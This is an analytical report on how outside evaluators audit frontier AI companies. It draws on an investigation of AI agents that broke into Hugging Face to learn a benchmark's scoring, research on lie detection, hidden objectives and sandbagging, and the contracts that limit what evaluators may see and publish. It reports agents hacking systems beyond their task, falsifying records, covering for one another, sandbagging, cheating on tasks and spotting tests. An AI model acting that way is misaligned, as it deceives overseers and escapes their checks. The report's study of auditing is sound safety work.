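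GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, accounting for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that it might have lied to protect other agents, and that they were not confident they would have noticed. The investigators needed AI to cover so much material in the time they had, but repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would have been a useful check.

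Some of their findings depend more on this analysis than others do. There is no serious doubt that the board existed and the attack happened, because people read many of the messages directly and Hugging Face had its own evidence of the break-in. The figure of 700 attackers came from an AI classification of the transcripts. If it were wrong by 10% in either direction, the true number would be between 630 and 770, which would hardly change anyone's view of the incident.

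The finding about motive is less secure. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scoring worked, and less to steal solutions. This conclusion rests partly on an AI's classification of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI classified about 60% of them as mainly interested in the scoring, and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' records. But the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and said that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent that wanted another agent's records might have been looking for solutions or for information about the scoring.

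Findings that something did not happen are the weakest. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered warning a human about what was happening, and none that tried to. But the investigators knew that such searches could miss things. Their first search for deception had missed the falsified records, and a later search designed to find them still missed several. The search for warnings could therefore have missed a few attempts, though it is much less likely to have missed hundreds.

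### Can an invited investigator be frank?

METR depends on companies' goodwill, because they can decline to invite it again. It acknowledged in the Frontier Risk Report that this had influenced its decisions to object to relatively few of the companies' redactions and to sometimes leave out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment. A reader who commented on the report's summary thought these admissions might be its most important part, and wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

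The same concern applies to the Hugging Face investigation, and Wijk and colleagues raised it themselves. They wrote that they knew a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this had affected some of their choices during drafting, editing and redaction. They said they still stood by their substantive claims and conclusions. They also argued that OpenAI had been very forthcoming with answers and additional data, and that the investigation set a strong precedent.

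The defence is reasonable on the main facts. The investigators published several things that a timid evaluator might have left out, including how little of the activity OpenAI's first selection contained and how much of their own analysis they could not check. They twice told OpenAI in private that their evidence was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back both times. An investigator mainly anxious to please would have had an easy excuse to stop after the first two days.

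The defence is less convincing about emphasis. People outside OpenAI can't see which examples the investigators left out or how they first described the ones they kept, so they can't judge how much concern for the relationship softened the report. The agreed limits probably mattered more, because the investigators were not asked whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack, and even frank answers to the seven questions would not have settled that.

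OpenAI published its own account of the incident on the same day, 26 August. The investigators had not seen it beforehand, and checking its claims was not part of their task. OpenAI had drawn on their work, but their investigation is not an endorsement of the company's account.

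## How much access a reliable finding needs

The Hugging Face investigators could not query the main model involved, and nobody can rerun their inquiry with fuller access to see what they missed. Researchers can make that comparison in an experiment, where they build or alter the models themselves. They know what is wrong with each model, so they can measure how often auditors with different kinds of access find it.

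### Trading access for queries and computing power

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated auditors with *probes*, small neural networks that learn to answer one question about another model. They jointly varied how much of the model the probe had access to, how many queries it got, and the probe's size, which was their measure of computing power. With the least access, a probe received only the model's answers. Greater access added the model's confidence in each answer, then its *hidden layers*, the intermediate stages of its calculation, starting with the one closest to the answer.

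They tried three tasks:

- Estimating a fairness gap, which is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people.
- Detecting substituted answers. The auditor asks about one case, and the developer returns the model's answer to another. For example, a lender might answer a question about a rejected applicant with the approval of someone very similar.
- Detecting lies in the replies of four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights.

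For the last two tasks, a probe's score is the chance that it rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| | Fairness gap | Substituted answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
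| Effect of more access | Error fell by 1 to 3 percentage points | Average score rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 | First hidden layer added 0.13, each further one 0.01 or less |
| Effect of more queries | Error fell by 4 to 10 points with larger probes | Score rose up to about 100 queries | Added 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |
| Effect of a larger probe | Error fell by 2 to 10 points | Little, except for the smallest probes | Added at most 0.035 with 3,000 queries |

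Queries and computing power could largely replace access in the fairness task, because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers. The auditor's main problem is sampling error. If a lender's model approves 60% of one group and 50% of another, an estimate from 50 random applicants in each group will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, as much as the gap itself. With 5,000 in each group, the typical error falls to about 1 point. The same applies to a claim that a model succeeds 80% of the time, as long as the model behaves normally during the test.

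The probe needed access to hidden layers to detect substituted answers. When given only "approve" or "reject", it did no better than guessing, however many queries it had, because either answer is plausible for either applicant. Adding the hidden layer closest to the input helped even when the probe already had the others, probably because that layer keeps information about the applicant that later layers lose. But the simulated developer passed on the other applicant's hidden layers along with the answer. A real developer who knew an auditor would read those layers might try to fake them too, although this is harder than changing one word.

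In the lie-detection task, more access soon stopped helping. The probes scored 0.92 on average with 100 queries and one hidden layer, slightly better than the 0.90 with 3,000 queries and no hidden layers. With both the layer and the 3,000 queries, they scored 0.98. Results differed widely between models. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, whose lies were easier to detect from the text alone. For Mistral's model, extra queries could make up for missing hidden layers. A rule about access based on tests of Gemma would therefore have given Mistral's auditors too little access.

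Even a score of 0.98 may not be enough to accuse a model of lying. A detector with that score might catch 90% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest replies. If one reply in a thousand is a lie, fewer than 2% of the replies the detector flags will be lies.

### From small models to frontier systems

Another experiment found that queries alone can be enough for a small model. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained models to predict how stroke patients would fare and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, such as too low a risk for a particular group of patients. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audit each copy three times, using only the copy's predictions for made-up patients. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. Giving it the weights of two unflawed networks hardly improved its descriptions of them. But of the problems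 it reported that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of those were real but small irregularities, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model.

These models had only 25 inputs, and a planted flaw appeared whenever a patient fitted its conditions. An auditor can systematically vary 25 inputs, but not every text that someone might send to a language model. Unlike a stroke model, a language model might also recognise a test and behave differently.

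The simulated audits by Goyal and colleagues differ from a real one in other ways:

- The classifiers in the first two tasks had five inputs and three small hidden layers.
- The probes for those tasks learned from more than 1,000 similar models whose true answers the researchers knew. No evaluator has 1,000 frontier models with known faults to practise on.
- "Computing power" meant the size of the probe. This says little about how much computing an evaluator needs to run a model on long tasks or to have AI agents read its transcripts.
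- The probes could not choose their next question after seeing an answer, as a human evaluator would.
- The paper's contour plots show the best of 64 runs for each combination of resources, while an evaluator doesn't know which of her attempts is the best.

The lie-detection task used real language models, but the probes learned mostly from lies the researchers had instructed the models to tell. When Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on other kinds of lies, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, the probes for two models did no better than guessing, and access to the hidden layers made them worse. An evaluator looking for a kind of deception nobody has seen before should expect results closer to these lower scores.

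The experiments are therefore better evidence of which resource matters for which question than of how much of it an evaluator needs. There is good reason to expect averages to depend on the number of queries for a model of any size, but one hidden layer was enough to detect lies in only three of the four models.

### The auditing game

In 2025 Anthropic researchers ran an *auditing game*, in which four teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. The objective concerned *reward models*, programs that score a language model's answers during training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how the researchers had prepared the model:

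1. They trained it on invented documents describing about 50 biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that end with a film recommendation.
2. They trained it to exploit most of these biases, and kept a few back to see whether it would exploit those too.
3. They trained it to conceal what it was doing.

Three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues note that these teams succeeded because they had access to the model's weights and training data, and that the fourth team, which was limited to ordinary queries, failed.

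This is weaker evidence for the value of deep access than it sounds. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with ordinary queries. The game also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the weights and how much from the training data. A team that could search the data might find the documents about biases, but a real model's training data may contain no such description of its faults.

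The replication used an openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B. Two unusual ways of prompting had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples in the original, but both failed almost completely on the new model. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside the model that appeared when it exploited a bias. They didn't run a new game, so nobody knows whether finding the pattern would have helped a team.

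*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) later tested many more models. It gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. With ordinary chat it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by generating many varied openings for the model to continue, without looking inside it. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity helped with the easiest models, but on average they made the agent slightly less successful with the models most strongly trained not to confess.

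The agent often misread or ignored useful evidence, so a better investigator might have gained more from the internal tools. The best tool also needed more access than a customer's chat window provides, because it bypassed the usual user-assistant format. Evaluators could get this access without seeing any weights.

### Models that hide what they can do

An auditor checking a claim that a model lacks a capability has to consider *sandbagging*, in which a model performs below its real ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK's AI Security Institute helped run. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests, and another team had to identify which ones. After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and the models' internal activity, the second team had classified one of the five correctly. With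 another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, while random guessing would have averaged two and a half.

Training was much better at removing the underperformance than at detecting it. Training on a single correct example of the task brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, which is why the team couldn't tell them apart from the sandbagging ones. But an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do can train it on a few examples and test it again, without knowing why it failed earlier.

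The result comes from one team and a few models deliberately built to underperform, and Taylor and colleagues warn that underperformance that arises on its own might be harder to correct. Less secretive models are easier to catch. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly, and did not accuse either of two harmless ones.

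### Two scales of access and assurance

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3. They match these to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining it exactly. In their reading, AL1 corresponds to the Code's "best practice", AL2 to its "state of the art", and AL3 to methods beyond that. *Frontier AI Auditing* instead proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how confident an auditor can be in conclusions about a company.

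Applied to different kinds of capability claim, the levels would work roughly as follows:

| Level | What the evaluator gets | Claims she could verify | Claims she could not verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, chain of thought, versions without refusals or filters, at least 20 working days | Results and success rates on her own tests | That the model lacks an ability, if it may be sandbagging |
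| AL2 | Also word probabilities, *fine-tuning* (further training on her own examples), and a description of the company's tests | That the model still fails after training on the task | That the company ran its own tests as described |
| AL3 | Also full internals, details of the training data, and the company's full test reports and transcripts | That the company's scores match its transcripts | That the transcripts are complete |
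| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months with one system, plus the company's statements | That the system shows an ability in standard tests | That it lacks an ability that takes skill to elicit |
| AAL-2 | Months with key systems, samples of logs, and staff interviews | That the company's success rates are reproducible and not cherry-picked in the areas she examined | Anything that depends on records outside her sample |
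| AAL-3 | Years of monitoring, with authority to examine any system or decision | How the company trained a model, and that it hid no large training run | Any of this, if the company has compromised the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, and several independent teams | The same, even if the company is trying to deceive her | That no future method will elicit an ability |

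The main difference is that the access levels concern one model, while the assurance levels concern the whole company. An evaluator with AL3 could examine every weight of the model she was given and still not know that the company was using a more capable one internally. This may not matter if the claim is about what one named model can do, but to verify that a company has no model above some level of danger, she would need something like AAL-3.

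In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* called AAL-1 achievable and recommended it as the minimum for frontier developers, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It estimated, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, about $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million a year at the top two levels. It considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible.

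Charnock and colleagues based their access levels on earlier research, discussions with experts and their reading of the Code, and the experiments only partly support the ranking. An evaluator checking a success rate would usually gain more from extra queries at AL1 than from reading hidden layers at AL3. One checking an absence claim has a strong reason to want AL2, because it includes fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues also say that different kinds of access don't appear to replace one another. That was true for substituted answers but not for fairness gaps, so a contract or standard should start from the claim and then specify which access, how many queries and how much computing the evaluator needs.

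### What limited access protects

The two papers on access acknowledge several reasons for companies to resist giving more of it:

- *Theft.* Researchers have used the word probabilities that a commercial model returned to work out details of its design, and access to its internals might let an evaluator recover some of its weights.
- *Imitation.* A competitor can train its own model on another model's answers. An evaluator who works for several companies might also carry ideas from one to another.
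- *Privacy.* People can sometimes extract training data from a model by querying it, and that data may include personal information.
- *Misuse.* A version without refusals could help a dishonest evaluator, or someone who stole her password, to carry out a cyberattack.

Limiting evaluators to ordinary queries doesn't remove these risks. Goyal and colleagues point out that people can use ordinary queries to copy a model's behaviour, extract its training data and get around its safeguards. Once a company has released a model, its customers can try all of this, and they far outnumber evaluators. The case for caution is stronger for unreleased models and for material that customers never see, such as raw chains of thought.

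Some protections would barely hinder the evaluator. In the lie-detection task, a company could have withheld all but one hidden layer, and the average score would have dropped by 0.01 or less in each case. To keep the probes small, Goyal and colleagues also averaged that layer over the whole reply and reduced it to 256 numbers, and the probes still reached 0.98. The researchers did not test how much a thief could learn from the compressed version.

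A company can also let evaluators fine-tune a model on its servers. The evaluators send examples and test the result without receiving the weights. OpenAI has offered customers this kind of fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues think frontier companies could already provide everything in AL2 without serious security risks.

Another option is to reduce the number of answers each auditor has to collect. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) analyses a procedure in which the developer and the auditors publicly choose a set of test cases and the developer runs the model on all of them. Detecting an error of size g takes on the order of 1/g² test cases, but each auditor needs only about 1/g runs of her own to check the developer's statistics. For an error of one percentage point, that means roughly 10,000 cases and 100 runs per auditor, though the exact numbers would differ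 by some constant factor.

Access to internals would matter much more if the evaluator suspected substituted answers, because the probes detected nothing from the answers alone. In that case, secure hardware could sign each answer together with hashes of the question and the model, which would expose a substitution without revealing any hidden layers. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions a pilot in which Anthropic and the AI Security Institute tried evaluations inside secure hardware, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

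Secrecy can't justify a short deadline, because evaluators can have more time without seeing more of a company's secrets. The Code of Practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but according to Charnock and colleagues, the AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. More time would have let them rerun failed tests and design new ones, though it would also have meant more work for Anthropic's staff and perhaps a later release.

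## Contracts and laws that decide what evaluators may see and publish

Evaluators normally sign a contract before an AI company shows them anything. The contract sets which records they can read, which employees they can question, and what the company can keep out of their published report. Legislators have begun to regulate some of these matters too, but their laws differ in who inspects and how much the public learns.

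### How a private finding reaches the public

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a well-documented example. Wijk and colleagues describe a process that went roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work. It could remove any other non-public information from the public report.
2. The investigators wrote a private report for OpenAI, with more than 100 raw excerpts from the agents' chains of thought.
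3. OpenAI commented on the public version. The investigators corrected mistakes and also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone.
4. OpenAI removed what it considered secret and limited the raw excerpts to thirty.
5. The two sides looked for wording they could both accept to tell readers what was missing.
6. The investigators added a *redaction summary statement*, a note on whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions that the report did not describe.

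The investigators paraphrased some of the excerpts they could not quote. They put the paraphrases in curly brackets, and used angle brackets where they were unsure what the agent had meant. A paraphrase is weaker evidence than a quotation because it mostly gives readers the investigators' view, while the agent's exact words would let them form their own. This matters especially for the agents' motives, which the investigators found hard to classify.

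Other cuts did little harm. OpenAI removed some figures about the length of the transcripts and part of one agent's name, which is replaced by "[big]" in the report. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how much information readers have lost.

Changes of emphasis and tone are harder to assess, because a redaction summary covers only what the company removed. A serious finding can remain in the report but be moved to a footnote. As a possible safeguard, the evaluator could publish a hash of her private report on the day she delivers it. If a court or the company later released that report, readers could check that it was the version she delivered.

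### What a redaction summary statement covers

The Hugging Face report and the Frontier Risk Report, METR's joint assessment of four companies, both state in nearly identical words that the companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from what the report notes. The companies could still have removed a lot of other material. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgment. The companies also removed interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mention every one of these cuts.

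Material that an evaluator considers unimportant may matter to a reader with a different question. According to Sato, METR's report on GPT-5 left out the wording of OpenAI's "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. The cuts may not have affected METR's conclusions, but a researcher who wanted to know whether GPT-5 recognised when it was being tested would have found the longer extracts useful.

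OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if it believed that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with 0% of the comparison samples. If a contract had allowed Apollo to publish only the scores, readers would have seen the reassuring result but not the signs that the model suspected a test.

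OpenAI's playbook also describes METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4. The model at first appeared to have a time horizon of about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about six after people reviewed its successes and found that it had cheated on some of them. OpenAI recommends that evaluators publish the checks behind such corrections, along with the claim they tested, the set-up, the number of attempts and the elicitation methods. This is all "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", so in practice the contract still determines how much evaluators can publish.

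In November 2026 METR published a summary of what Anthropic had redacted from its assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the information it removed was confidential and could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said its descriptions covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

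Readers of that assessment at least know that they are relying on METR's judgment, and that the judgment was difficult, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Relying on a single inspector matters more when the evidence is ambiguous, because another inspector might have reached a different conclusion. Readers should therefore be less confident in METR's conclusion than if the evidence were clear enough for most competent inspectors to read it the same way.

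An evaluator who sees both versions of a document can also judge whether the company had good reasons for its cuts. METR (2025) did this for Anthropic's first sabotage report. It found that Anthropic's stated reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately. But a company can avoid this scrutiny by never putting the evidence in its report. For its February 2026 section on automated research, Anthropic published only summaries of its internal tests, monitoring and staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic had made no specific redactions for METR to comment on, and that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying evidence.

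### Approval rights and silent exits

A company that can refuse permission to publish has more power over an evaluator's report than one that can only remove secrets from it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. One excerpt allowed evaluators to use their results for non-commercial research but required OpenAI's written approval before they published. OpenAI said it checked reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

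These excerpts define confidential information very broadly, to include the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work for OpenAI and the terms of the contract. An evaluator bound by all these restrictions could not tell readers what she had found or, without permission, what was stopping her. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but the model may be obsolete by then.

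According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), evaluators could publish without OpenAI's approval if they had tested the released model independently. The approval requirement therefore applied mainly to work done before release, when bad results could still have affected the decision to release the model.

Companies have a fair reason to check a report for mistakes, but they can do so without a veto. METR sent the companies a draft of the Frontier Risk Report, but they had no right to approve the public text. METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. It called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit some reports for approval.

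METR also let each company leave its pilot silently until the company approved the use of its non-public information. Suppose that 30% of AI companies have poor safeguards, that half of these would leave once they saw where the assessment was heading, and that none of the others would. Only about 18% of the remaining companies would have poor safeguards, so the industry would look safer than it was. An evaluator could prevent this by naming the participants before the work starts. METR offered the silent exit partly to get companies to join, and a stricter rule might have left it with fewer than four participants.

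### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

In October, Reuters reported that the two companies had nonetheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the negotiations. They said both companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, according to one of the sources, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

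Both companies disputed parts of the story. Anthropic said the story did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

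These replies leave much of Reuters' account unrefuted. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI's answer depends on what counts as confidential. Under the definition in its 2025 contracts, a right to remove confidential information could cover nearly everything an evaluator had learned about an unreleased model. Reuters had also seen a contract that could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, so its story did not rely only on unnamed sources.

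The companies were worried that evaluators working in their offices might take secrets to competitors. One source said the companies were discussing whether employees should observe the evaluators at work, and whether to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Restricting evaluators to one company at a time seems a reasonable way to prevent leaks, though it would make comparing companies harder for one team. Having employees observe would let the company see which questions the evaluators were pursuing before they had finished. The court order on Microsoft's training data avoided this problem by keeping Microsoft's observers outside the room.

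Critics also objected that Anthropic and OpenAI were choosing their own evaluators. In September Anthropic had named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, before settling what Faculty could see or how it would report. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, said evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

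More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter that set out evaluators' minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. The letter has no legal force, but it may help a small evaluator that would struggle to insist on these terms alone.

### Anthropic's three levels of evaluator

On 15 October Anthropic announced it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. It wanted evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it did and to share their evidence and reasoning with the public. It also said evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

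Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings but could require narrowly defined redactions, which METR could question in public without revealing what they covered.

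The company was developing three levels:

- At the first level, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- At the second level, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact, and they can publicly challenge the redactions.
- At the third level, which METR has, they get employee-like access and similar publication rights to those at the second.

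SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, started at the first level. Its task was to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards.

A trial period is a sensible precaution against leaks, but it gives new evaluators a reason to please the company. SecureBio needed Anthropic's approval for its review while waiting to learn whether it would get better terms. There is no evidence that this influenced its work. The risk would be smaller if someone other than Anthropic made the decision, or if Anthropic published the conditions for getting better terms in advance.

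In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), one of its reports of 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Under this arrangement, Anthropic evidently did not stop METR from publishing a disagreement about one of Anthropic's main safety judgments.

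Anthropic had much more control over the evidence. Both reports of 5 November state that it could redact any non-public information, which is broader than the "narrowly defined" redactions it had described three weeks earlier. The work may have started under different terms. Either way, METR could state its conclusions about how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, but could not show readers most of the best evidence for them.

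### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

After Anthropic promised embedded evaluators employee-level access in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The AI newsletter thezvi quotes the main terms:

- Apollo Research would put six people inside OpenAI for four months. They would assess whether training had rewarded models for working against their developers, whether strong tests could bring out such behaviour, whether models had attempted it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
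- METR would look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It could set its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depended on the two sides agreeing on its scope.
- Transluce would spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It could not publish results about models that OpenAI used only internally.
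- Goodfire would analyse the internal workings of models during training. Its findings were mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it would also publish some of them.

These arrangements provide different kinds of outside checks. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but a group that mainly helps a company's researchers is closer to a contractor than an inspector. Transluce can inspect the tests, but the public won't see its results for the internal models, and outsiders have no other way to examine those models.

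Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its report, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. This rule is better than an unrestricted right to redact, but a company can usually find another reason to remove an unfavourable finding. For example, a log that shows a safeguard failing probably also shows how the safeguard works, which OpenAI could call confidential. The published terms don't name an outside arbitrator, so Apollo has no one to rule on a dispute over OpenAI's reasons, whereas the newspapers suing OpenAI can ask a judge.

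A separate rule covers what employees say. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week in October. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally attests that it is true, or if Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest and no record exists, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

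The rule has a legitimate purpose, because an engineer may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. However, interviews are most valuable for learning things that nobody wrote down, and the rule leaves the decision about those to OpenAI. When Apollo asks for an attestation, it also tells OpenAI what somebody said. If OpenAI has approved a short list of interviewees, it may be able to guess who said it, and employees who realise this may say less.

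### Do the agreements meet Altman's pledge?

Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an evaluator's team and can choose which staff they speak to. It can also withhold information from Apollo, one of the evaluators, if sharing it is technically infeasible or for security or intellectual property reasons. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which is a reason for caution about its tone, but it took the conditions on Apollo from Apollo's own announcement. According to thezvi, the evaluators also cannot see employees' Slack messages, and none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

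OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluation, according to *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, the Russian outlet Pravda.ru's summary of an interview with the American broadcaster NPR. OpenAI also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement between President Trump and several AI companies.

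The critics are right that OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of full access. An ordinary employee can write to a colleague without asking management and can read old discussions to find out what people were worried about, but the evaluators can't do either. METR's access at Anthropic also has gaps, but OpenAI's agreements are narrower, and OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was less expansive than the one METR had proposed. The accord is a much easier standard to meet than the pledge because it didn't specify how companies should conduct the reviews. The agreements may still produce useful findings, and they would look better as a first stage if OpenAI set a date for full access.

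The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI said it fired them for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The three disputed this and said they had never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but whatever the reason for the firings, other employees may now hesitate to talk candidly to evaluators.

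The terms in use between late 2025 and November 2026 differ most in what the evaluator can say about missing material:

| Arrangement | What the company can remove | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts | Anything confidential, and it must approve the publication | Little without permission, since the contract is confidential too |
| Frontier Risk Report | Any non-public fact about itself, and it can leave silently | Which removals METR considers highly relevant |
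| Hugging Face report | Any non-public information, except the general scope and terms | Whether the report leaves any important removal undescribed |
| METR's November reports on Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted, and whether findings depend on it |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | How removals and refused attestations limit its conclusions |

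### Writing for a company that can say no next time

Even when a contract gives the company no veto, the company can choose not to invite the evaluator again. METR admits that this has influenced its drafting and its choice of redactions to contest.

OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside evaluators and says that payment never depends on the result. METR refuses payment, which removes one source of pressure. But an evaluator that takes no money still needs access, and for a group whose purpose is to study unreleased models, losing access could be worse than losing a fee. That risk may lead even honest staff to ask for slightly stronger proof before publishing criticism than before publishing praise.

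This pressure probably affects minor criticisms more than serious ones, since an evaluator that hid a serious danger would risk its reputation. Suppose an evaluator has a 5% chance of leaving out a serious fault it found and a 50% chance of leaving out a minor one. The odds that it found a serious fault then fall by a factor of 20 if its report mentions none, while the odds for a minor fault only halve. A reader can therefore put some trust in METR's overall conclusions while assuming that it knows of more small problems than it has published.

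Evaluators would be under less pressure if a company could not easily replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one. Fixed terms of several years would help, as would requiring the company to explain publicly why it ended an arrangement. A law requiring inspections would help more, provided the company doesn't choose the inspector.

### What the law compels

The European Union's AI Act lets a public authority choose the inspector. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and other information from a model's developer. If these are not enough to show whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the developer's programming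 interface or by other technical means, and can ask for source code.

A developer that refuses access or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike METR, the Commission can choose the inspector and penalize refusal. The public may not learn much more, because the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and doesn't oblige the Commission to publish an evaluation. Outsiders would still have to trust someone else's reading of the evidence, though the company would not have picked that reader.

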